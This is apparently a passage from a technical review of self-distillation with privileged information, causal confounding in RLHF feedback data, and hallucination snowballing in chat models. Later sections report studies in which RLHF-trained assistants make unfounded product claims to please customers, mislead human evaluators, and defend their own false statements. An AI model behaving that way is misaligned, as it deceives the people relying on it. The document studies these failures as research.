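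### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and responds to whatever the learner does. For large language models, a cheap stand-in is the model itself with extra text in its prompt. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation:

1. The student reads a mathematics problem and writes an answer, which the software cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
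2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
3. The software places the student's answer after the teacher's prompt, as if the teacher were writing it, and records the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. The teacher itself writes nothing.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

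The loss is

E over the student's own answers y of (1/|y|) · Σ KL(π_T(· | x, c, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

where c is the reference solution, |y| is the length of the answer and the sum runs over its tokens. The only new element compared with ordinary on-policy distillation is c, the privileged information. Teacher and student start out with the same parameters, so the teacher is better informed but no more capable. Zhao and colleagues also cap the contribution of each vocabulary entry, because a few stylistic words would otherwise dominate the training.

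A related method replaces the teacher's reference solution with error messages from running the student's code. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field by Robert and Qader (2026), reports that more than two hundred works on this kind of self-distillation had appeared by August 2026.

### Why the student learns an average

The student can't see c, so it can't match a teacher whose next token depends on c. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, and Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, both prove what it learns instead. Write h for everything the student sees, which is the problem and its own answer so far, and q_c for the teacher's probabilities given h and the solution c. The teacher's average behaviour is

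q̄(a | h) = Σ P(c | h) · q_c(a | h)

where the sum runs over the possible solutions. The expected loss at h then splits into two parts:

E[KL(q_c ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_c ‖ q̄)] + KL(q̄ ‖ π)

Only the second part depends on the student, and it is zero when π equals q̄. The first part measures how much the solution helps predict the teacher's next token beyond what the student can already see. Training cannot remove this part, which Hossain and colleagues call the privileged imitation gap.

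Suppose the teacher has seen a restaurant's menu, while the student knows only that the restaurant is equally likely to serve cheeseburgers or tacos. The teacher writes "cheeseburgers" with probability 0.95 if the restaurant serves them and 0.05 if it serves tacos. The student does best by writing "cheeseburgers" half the time, and a loss of about 0.49 remains at that token however long training continues.

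On-policy self-distillation uses the intervening formula, as counterfactual teaching does, though this is an inference from the formulas and not a result from either paper. In both methods, the student writes the history without knowing the hidden fact, and a teacher who knows it supplies the target for the next step. If the student wrote "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" as a guess, the sentence is no evidence about c, so the two menus keep equal weight in P(c | h). The average teacher therefore contradicts the sentence about half the time, provided that a teacher holding the taco menu would correct it. If an informed employee had written the sentence, the cheeseburger menu would have a weight of 0.95, and the student would learn to build on the claim.

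The two methods still differ in important ways. Like other teacher models, a language model that has seen the menu may build on a false sentence instead of correcting it. Self-distillation on mathematics also lacks factual teaching, because nothing in the outside world responds to what the student writes.

Experiments on mathematics are an imperfect test of confounding even when they withhold the solution, mainly because the answer, unlike a hidden menu, follows from the problem the student sees. A student with unlimited ability could work it out, and the teacher would then have no advantage. A real student can't always do so, and has to treat problems with different answers as if they were alike. The averaging argument then applies approximately, but the student lacks skill as well as information.

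The proof also assumes the exact KL divergence. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the cap in the usual loss removes at least 94% of the positive part of the divergence, so the average only roughly describes the target of real training.

### Gains with and without the solution

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer directly or first write out long reasoning in "thinking" mode. On the 2025 AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps, then slipped to 41.1% after 100. Its average over three competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% at step 100. SFT on the reference solutions lowered that average to 35.8%, and reinforcement learning on checked answers raised it to 37.7% at best. The larger models gained less by step 100, with increases of 1.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.2 at 4 billion.

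Robert and Qader warn that picking the best checkpoint inflates such figures, and that the AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. The small model's improvement does seem real. Feng and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds, and the average rose from 38.6% to 42.8%.

It is less clear that the solution caused the improvement. The student wrote its training answers in direct mode, while the teacher scored them in thinking mode, so the two would have disagreed even without a solution. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) removed the solution from the teacher's prompt but kept this difference in mode. The average score across the three sizes of Qwen3 rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the solution and to 55.4% without it, so about 70%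 of the gain required no privileged information.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran a larger set of controls on 384 test problems. They trained copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with teachers that saw different things:

| What the teacher saw | Gain at step 100 (points) |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.8 |
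| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A complete record of long reasoning | 2.4 |

The polished solution's 1.3-point lead over no reference was not statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six kinds of reference. In a different model, SmolLM3, the complete record of reasoning added 2 points at step 50, but by step 100 every version had fallen below its starting score.

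Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method mostly transfers ability from one mode to the other. In their account, the teacher's thinking-mode probabilities change parameters that both modes share, and the student then reasons better in thinking mode. If so, the original result is weak evidence about the effect of hidden information, because most of the gain would have occurred even if nothing had been hidden from the student.

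### Losses on long reasoning

When the student also writes its training answers in thinking mode, showing the teacher the solution can harm the student. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models this way, and all five got worse. The average score over three competitions fell most for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and least for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, by 0.8 points.

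Their most informative comparison used the small Qwen3 model as the student throughout and changed only the teacher:

| Teacher | Shown the solution | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Larger Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | No | 39.2% |
| Larger Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

With the larger teacher, the student trained on its own answers under the same limit of 4,096 tokens, whether or not the teacher saw the solution. Showing the teacher the solution was the only difference, and it turned a gain of 2.0 points into a loss of 2.2. Training on a model's own contexts therefore doesn't protect it from harm by a teacher that has information it lacks. The limit on training length can't fully explain the loss, because it also applied when the teacher didn't see the solution.

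The losses appeared mainly when the models had room for long answers. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before training or better, but with 32,000 or more they generally did worse. Their answers had become shorter and contained fewer signs of reconsideration. Training with the informed larger teacher cut the student's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 per thousand tokens, while the uninformed version of the same teacher left it at 3.8. In one solution that reached the right answer, the student had written "but" to question an earlier step, and the informed teacher gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did.

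This effect is expected from the averaging argument. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to stop and check, whichever solution it has, so an average over such teachers rarely stops to check either. The student may spread its probability over several continuations, as it should without the solution, but none of those continuations expresses uncertainty.

Kaur and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't establish that the missing words cause the lower scores, and later results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that informed teachers also discourage words such as "wait" when the student answers directly, but that this training raised scores. When they reduced the training pressure on these words, the student used them about as often as before.

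Kaur and colleagues also found that showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when deployed. In their example, a teacher that knows the exact position of every car successfully trains a driver that has only a camera, because the driver can recover most of those positions from the image. A student facing a hard problem can reconstruct neither the answer nor the solution, so the rule alone doesn't explain why showing the solution did more harm. How strongly the information changes the teacher's behaviour also seems to matter.

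### Where the informed teacher is ahead

Hossain and colleagues measured the value of the solution directly. They took answers the student had already written, cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and let the model continue with different information in its prompt. The percentages are the share of continuations that reached the correct answer:

| Information in the prompt | Failed answers, 1.7 billion parameters | Failed answers, 4 billion | Correct answers, 1.7 billion |
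|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to a different problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |

The student corrected more than a third of its own failed answers by trying again from the middle, so the openings of these answers were often recoverable. The teacher, which had read the solution, did far better from the same openings, but partly because it could work towards an answer it already knew. A student that imitates this without knowing the answer gains nothing. When the student was already on the right track, access to the solution made almost no difference.

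This is a problem for the idea that an informed teacher can show a student how to recover from mistakes. The teacher can help most after a mistake, but its behaviour then also depends most on information the student lacks. In ordinary self-distillation of the smaller model, 72% of the training answers never reached a verified result, mostly because they hit the length limit.

Hossain and colleagues therefore changed which answers the student trains on. Their method, OASIS, samples eight answers per problem and keeps the shortest correct one. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of the reference solution. OASIS raised average scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, whereas the gain from ordinary self-distillation shrank from 3.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.1 at 8 billion. OASIS does better than ordinary self-distillation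 with a less informed teacher, but it also uses more samples and a program that checks final answers, so some of its benefit may come from selecting correct answers, as in reinforcement learning.

### A perfect teacher who transfers nothing

Feng and colleagues constructed a task in which the teacher always succeeds but the student learns nothing from the teacher. An answer is a string of T binary digits and is correct only if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so it succeeds with probability 2/2^T, or about 0.2% for ten digits.

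The student first writes a complete answer. The teacher sees all of it, including the last digit, B, and its policy is to write B at every position. Left to write its own answer, the teacher produces T copies of B and always succeeds. In training, it scores the student's answer instead. At each position it gives probability 1 to B, but the student has seen only the digits before that position, and these say nothing about how the last coin toss will turn out. B is 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, so the average target is

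q̄(0 | h) = q̄(1 | h) = ½

which is exactly what the student does already. The teacher and student disagree strongly at every position, by log 2 or about 0.69, but all of this disagreement belongs to the part of the loss that training can't reduce.

The student could succeed every time by choosing any first digit and repeating it, so its problem here is not a lack of information about the world. A teacher that did this would also be perfect, and distillation would transfer all of its skill, because the rule depends only on digits the student can see. A teacher's success rate therefore doesn't determine how much a student can learn from it.

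RLHF would handle the task differently, because its reward can be computed without the hidden digit and favors internally consistent answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula for the best RLHF model multiplies the probability of each of the two correct ten-digit strings by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The trained model would then succeed about 98% of the time.

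Feng and colleagues also prove when an informed teacher helps. The teacher has to favour, on average over what the student can't see, tokens after which the student would succeed more often if it continued as usual. Their method, PAST, is meant to meet this condition by training the teacher too. Where the student failed, the teacher learns to reach correct answers while staying close to the student's probabilities. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, PAST averaged 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the student's complete answer without training it added only 0.6 points, and training the teacher without showing it that answer added 0.1. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter student, PAST scored less than one point above the untrained model.

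### Why these are not tests of RLHF

Only the padlock experiment measures a false belief that a model has drawn from its own actions. It shows that training on the actual consequences of those actions can reduce the delusion. The self-distillation experiments measured accuracy and word choice, but not whether writing a guess made the model more confident in it. They do show that the teacher's knowledge can harm a student even when the student wrote every training context. Removing exposure bias and removing the effects of hidden information are therefore separate tasks in practice as well as in theory.

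A chat model in RLHF doesn't learn to predict outcomes, as the padlock model does, or receive a target for every token from an informed teacher, as the student in self-distillation does. Therefore, neither the padlock result nor the losses of thinking models can be attributed to RLHF.

With a different training step, the padlock experiment would still be a good test of RLHF. The model would play as before, a reward model would score each finished attempt, and the success marker would stay out of the training loss. Researchers could then measure the delusion again. Rewarding the model for opening the lock might teach it to keep flipping switches, and so open more locks, while its predictions of success stayed as wrong as before. Douglas and colleagues found the reverse, with predictions improving while the success rate hardly changed.

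## Causal analyses of human feedback data

A reward model learns from people's recorded judgements, which depend on who judged which answers. If a hidden factor affects both which answers people rate and how they rate them, the reward model can learn a preference that none of the raters has. RLHF then trains the chat model towards that preference, even if the chat model wrote every answer used in training.

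### What a reward model has to estimate

During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers that nobody has rated, so the reward model has to predict how a person would rate them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this in the terms of a medical trial. The "treatment" is a prompt x with two answers, y and y′. Each person has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every treatment, which is 1 if they would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′. The reward model should estimate E[L(x; y, y′)], the average over everyone, but the records give only the average over the people who saw that prompt and those answers.

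The two averages are equal under three conditions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the rater's real response to that prompt and those answers. This would fail if, say, the rating page cut off long answers.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Whatever determines which prompts and answers a rater sees has no connection with what that rater prefers, except through factors in the records.
- **Overlap.** Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of reaching every kind of rater.

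Even then, the records determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer does not change anyone's choice. This is not a problem for RLHF, because the best model depends only on those differences.

Overlap can't hold literally for text, since almost all possible answers are missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that ratings depend on a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length. A reward model can then score a new answer using people's ratings of other answers with the same features, as long as every combination of features occurs in the data.

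### A pooled average that points the wrong way

The following numbers are invented. Experts and novices each rate 100 answers, but experts mostly see short answers and novices mostly see long ones.

| Raters | Approve short answers | Approve long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Novices | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Pooled | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
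| Groups weighted equally | 45% | 55% |

Both groups prefer long answers, yet the pooled data favour short ones by 20 points. Experts approve of more answers in general, and most of the short answers went to them. Writing g for the group, the pooled figure for long answers is

P(approve | long) = Σ P(approve | long, g) · P(g | long) = 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.40

whereas the approval rate if everyone saw long answers is

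P(approve | do(long)) = Σ P(approve | long, g) · P(g) = 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.55

The only change is that P(g) replaces P(g | long), just as P(θ) replaced P(θ | a) in the prize-or-frog problem. An answer's length is evidence about who rated it, so the pooled average mixes that evidence with the effect of length.

A reward model that fits the pooled data would teach the chat model to write short answers, which both groups like less. Ten times as many records of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* about an automated judge that favours long answers. Reweighting solves the problem here because the records identify the experts and each group saw both short and long answers. If experts had seen only short answers and novices only long ones, no calculation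 could recover what experts think of long answers.

The example uses ratings of single answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which reduce some confounding because a rater applies the same standard to both answers, so any general generosity cancels out. Comparisons don't reduce the confounding that arises when groups want different things and see different prompts.

### When users write the prompts

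Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe an example of confounding by user expertise. Medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them that way. Other users ask simpler questions and see little jargon. Because expertise affects both the prompt and the preference, a reward model trained without information about the user may learn to favour jargon for everyone.

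This can be harmless. If only experts ask about a rare drug interaction, a reward model that scores technical answers to that question higher serves the people who will read them. It causes harm when the model also favors technical answers for other people or other questions, for instance when a worried patient asks about the same interaction.

To measure the harm, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset from Anthropic. Some of its raters wrote ordinary requests and judged which answer was more helpful, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was more harmless. An extended version of the dataset adds artificial labels for the opposite goal, so every pair has a judgement on both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of training examples in which the goal matched the type of prompt. At 50% there is no confounding, and at 100% prompt type and goal always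 go together. They then tested three reward models on pairs where the two did not match:

| Matching examples in training | Basic model | Separate output for each goal | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary is an extra network trained to predict the rater's goal from the reward model's internal representation of the text. The reward model is trained to make this prediction fail, so it discards information about the prompt type. Adversarial training helped most when confounding was strong but incomplete. When the goal and prompt type always matched, no design did much better than chance.

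As confounding increased from none to complete, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs fell by ten points, while its accuracy on matching pairs rose from 66.3% to 68.4%. A developer could easily miss the decline, because test data collected in the same way as the training data would have shown an improvement.

All three models received the rater's goal as an input, so the experiment tests a lack of overlap rather than a hidden confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real datasets rarely record what a user wanted. They suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their goals from earlier conversations.

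### When users choose whether to respond

Developers also collect feedback that users give while using a product, such as a thumbs-up. Most users give none, and those who give it may not be typical. Suppose that 80% of answers satisfy their users, that 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and that 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer then records 1.6 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down per 100 answers, which suggests that 44% of answers satisfy their users. The counts would be the same if 50% of answers satisfied their users and the click rates were 3.2% and 4%.

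Two recorded rates can't determine three unknowns without more information, so *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adds loose assumptions about how response rates vary between topics. In simulations built on a public dataset, the resulting estimates of overall quality were within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true value.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study a harder case, in which the only signal is whether a user copied the answer. People copy good factual answers into documents but seldom copy casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The method trains one network to estimate whether users like an answer and another to estimate whether they are disposed to act on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting reward model is unbiased if the estimated probability of each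 combination of liking and disposition is correct. Getting those estimates right is most of the difficulty, because the data show only the product of the two probabilities, so 0.8 × 0.1 can't be distinguished from 0.4 × 0.2. The experiments also simulated which users respond, so they don't show whether the method works with real users' habits.

### Length, tone and other misleading cues

Confounding can also come from the answers themselves. A writer who takes more care may produce a longer and more accurate answer. Even if raters care only about accuracy, a reward model can learn to reward length, because length predicts their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this causal misidentification.

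One experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers defined an artificial preference that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following ¾, then trained reward models on the resulting choices without giving them the two scores. On new pairs like those in training, accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 69.3% however strongly the two features were correlated. On pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. Such pairs are harder anyway, which explains the gap of about 5 points between the two kinds of test pairs at zero correlation, but the gap doubled as the correlation rose. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary preference data already have this weakness.

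Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for such cues in an open reward model before and after it trained on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature was worth:

reward = prompt effect + Σ βₖ · (1 if feature k is present, otherwise 0) + error

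Training raised the regression weight of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so the reward model learned its targets, but eloquent texts still scored higher. A regression can't prove that eloquence caused the higher scores, since eloquent texts may be better in ways the labels miss. Rewriting the texts gives more direct evidence. When Revel and colleagues made their tone more positive, the reward model's preferences matched the human choices less often.

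After training, the reward model still scored the answer that raters had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these mismatches may be due to rater error. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the raters' only 34% of the time on pairs where the reward model's ranking differed from theirs both before and after training, compared with 86% on pairs where the reward model's ranking matched theirs both times.

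*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides proposed remedies into two kinds. Some weaken the influence of misleading cues, for example by adding training pairs in which the cue no longer predicts the choice. Others strengthen the features that should matter by editing them and training on the result. Reported gains are modest. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model, which improved the trained chat model's accuracy in mathematics by 1.5% on familiar benchmarks and 1.1% on unfamiliar ones.

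*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead adjusts the reward model while it scores answers. Chat models trained with DPO on labels from the adjusted reward model did better in most cases, including when the comparison corrected for length. But the reward models' accuracy on standard benchmarks, which use stored pairs of answers, did not correlate with the quality of the chat models trained on their labels.

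No algorithm can determine on its own which cues are misleading. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length for a response depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a story. A reward model that ignored length would score both summaries and stories poorly.

### Causal preference optimisation

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, correct for confounding while training the language model. Their data are individual texts, each with a numerical rating. In their example of confounding, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings may fail to unlearn hate speech.

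Their aim is to maximise V(f), the average rating that a random person would give to a random text from model f. If a random draw decided who read which text, then

V(f) = average over rated texts of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] · Y

where Y is the rating, P_f(x) the probability that the model writes x, and P_R(x) the probability that the draw picked x. Lin and colleagues call training on this estimate causal preference optimisation (CPO). Suppose there are only two texts, each of which goes to half of the readers. They rate A at 0.6 on average and B at 0.9, and the model writes A 80% of the time. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate is ½ · (1.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.9) = 0.66, the correct average for that model.

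As with the full correction that Pang and He avoided in GOLD, the weights can vary wildly for long texts. Lin and colleagues reduce the variation with a second version, DR-CPO, which adds a predictor ĝ of people's ratings:

V(f) = average over rated texts of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] · (Y − ĝ(x)) + average of ĝ(x) over the model's texts

Suppose the predictor learned from confounded data and predicts 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Using its predictions alone, we would estimate the value of the model's output at 0.82. Data from the randomly assigned readers show that the predictions need corrections of −0.3 for A and +0.4 for B. The weighted average of these corrections is −0.16, so the corrected estimate is again 0.66. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the assignment probabilities or the predictor is correct. The reward model in RLHF plays the role of ĝ,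 but standard RLHF has no correction term, so any confounding in the reward model carries over to the chat model.

Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two datasets. One records whether readers judged comments to be hate speech, and the other records how far texts about the Hong Kong protests persuaded readers. GPT-4 compared 2,000 pairs of outputs for each entry in the table below. The predictor-only baseline is a simplified form of RLHF that uses ĝ without correction and trains on texts from a fixed model.

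| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO beats predictor-only training | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO beats predictor-only training | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| CPO beats plain fine-tuning | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| DR-CPO beats plain fine-tuning | 52.4% | 47.7% |

The gains are small given the margin of error of about 2 points, and DR-CPO had none on the Hong Kong texts, where ratings were hard to predict. The results are also in doubt because GPT-4, the judge, had an agreement with people of only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People's agreement with one another was even lower, at 0.17.

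The test of confounding is even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating in the predictor's training data. With predictor-only training, the model that used correct ratings beat the one that used reversed ratings 54.6% of the time, as expected. With DR-CPO, it won only 45.6% of the time, a result Lin and colleagues leave for future work. Reversing the ratings apparently helped DR-CPO about as much as it hurt predictor-only training, which suggests that much of the difference in both cases came from chance variation between training runs. Reversing every rating also simulates corrupt data better than it simulates a hidden common cause.

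The method's guarantee also depends on knowing the assignment probabilities. If texts are drawn from a fixed collection, any text outside it has a probability of zero, and most texts a language model writes are outside it. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues estimated P_R with a language model trained on the collection. This avoids zeros, but the method's estimate is then unbiased only if that language model or the predictor is correct.

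The same principle can be useful when most labels come from an AI judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) trains with DPO on a large set of AI-labelled pairs and uses a smaller human-labelled set to correct the judge's bias.

### What random assignment leaves unsolved

Randomly assigning raters to prompts and pairs of answers prevents the raters' characteristics from confounding the data, provided everyone completes the task. In the invented example, experts and novices would each see as many short answers as long ones, and the pooled figures would be the correct 45% and 55%. Paid labelling can come close to this, but a public chat site can't because its users choose their own questions. Randomising which models answer makes the comparison fair for each question, but people who ask about medicine still differ from those who ask for poems.

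Randomly assigning raters doesn't separate the effect of length from that of accuracy, because longer answers still tend to be more accurate whoever rates them. To separate them, developers need pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting. Where randomisation is impossible, Frauen and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis to calculate how much an unmeasured confounder could change the result.

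Disagreement among raters also remains, and RLHF can magnify it. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The standard reward model scores short answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the best RLHF model writes short answers 98% of the time. The reward model has estimated the average preference correctly, but the 40% of users who prefer long answers get them only 2% of the time.

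Some ratings may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up opinions on the spot when surveyed. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from feedback data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters also changes whose values the data represent, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily closer to people's real preferences.

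### Raters who do not know the answer

Random assignment can remove feedback-data confounding, which is caused by a hidden factor about the raters, but not action–observation confounding, which is caused by a hidden fact about the world. Randomly chosen raters who haven't seen the menu can't tell whether the fast-food chatbot is right about the cheeseburgers. If they prefer a confident answer, RLHF can make hedging rarer, as the worked example about a paper's author showed.

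Preference data give some sign that raters penalise hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four public datasets and found hedges such as "I think" in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of chosen ones. But raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic phrases like "I'm sure". In a separate experiment in the same paper, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so a model can sound certain merely by not hedging.

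These figures don't prove that raters disliked the hedging itself, since hedged answers may be wrong more often. *One Bias After Another* (2026) controlled for this by adding expressions of uncertainty to existing answers and scoring them with several reward models. Every model scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Feedback from ordinary use could also discourage hedging. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging a system's wrong answers lowered people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%. Honest hedging should have this effect, but a developer who used acceptance as the reward would train the model not to hedge.

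The best evidence about the effect on a chat model comes from a simulated shop. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant a table of product features that the customer could not see. The customer wanted one particular feature, and the table listed it as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. The percentages below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction:

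| Feature in the assistant's table | Claims it is present, before | After | Says it is unknown, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 |

When the table didn't specify the feature, RLHF changed the model from usually admitting ignorance to usually making an unfounded claim. The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold when the feature was unspecified and about 16-fold when the assistant could see that it was absent, so the increase was not limited to guessing. RLHF taught the model to tell customers what they wanted to hear, whether or not it knew the claim was false.

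In a companion study, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied what the rater knew. They trained one model on ratings made straight after the conversation and another on ratings made after the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A larger language model gave both sets of ratings. Two hundred people then tried the trained models. Their immediate ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first model and 3.69 for the second. After learning what they had bought, they rated the first model 2.65 and the second 3.71, and 64% regretted their choice with the first model, compared with 23% with the second.

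A customer who believes an unfounded claim makes much the same mistake as the model in an auto-suggestive delusion, because both treat a guess as if it came from someone who had checked. Showing the rater the outcome prevents this, since the contents of the box don't depend on what the assistant said about them. The result supports the condition that the reward must reflect the hidden fact, although the raters in training were simulated. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a consistent result with human evaluators, whose error rate in judging answers to questions rose from 40.8% to 48.2% after RLHF with a general reward model.

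This evidence does not show that RLHF strengthens the delusion itself. Liang and colleagues also estimated the shop assistant's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that RLHF had made it less committed to reporting the truth but not more confused about it. They compared its claims with its beliefs, but did not test whether making a claim changed its later beliefs.

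## Tests of released chat models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a released chat model without one stage of its training to see what that stage did. A test of such a model alone can show that an early mistake leads to later ones, but not whether RLHF made this better or worse. Researchers learn more by editing the text presented to a model as its own earlier output, or by comparing closely related versions of one model.

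### Snowballing hallucinations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A third asked whether a number was prime, and the right answer was always yes. Another third asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The rest listed twelve flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The right answer to the senator and flight questions was always no. To defend a wrong answer, a model had to make a specific false claim, such as a factorisation of a prime.

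Both models began more than 95% of their answers with yes or no, before any working. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4, for example, had written that 9,677 is 13 × 745, but when asked separately it answered that 13 was not a factor. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

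The right reply in these checks was always no, so a model that generally tended to say no would appear to recognize its mistakes. That tendency could explain the results for prime numbers, where the wrong first answer was also no, but not the results for senators and flights, where it was yes.

A transformer can't work out the harder questions of this kind in the single step before its first word, so its yes or no is partly a guess. When people write "No, it isn't prime", they have usually done the arithmetic already. An auto-suggestive delusion would therefore produce the false factorisation, with the result of the calculation as the hidden fact. Zhang and colleagues attribute it more generally to training models to write continuations consistent with their context. They did not test whether the models would defend someone else's wrong answer just as readily.

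Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 got the final answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. The instruction reduced early guesses but didn't change how the model continued after a wrong step.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed up the yes-or-no test with a study of long factual answers. It checked each claim in a model's answer and compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. For Qwen3 models, the ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 at 8 billion.

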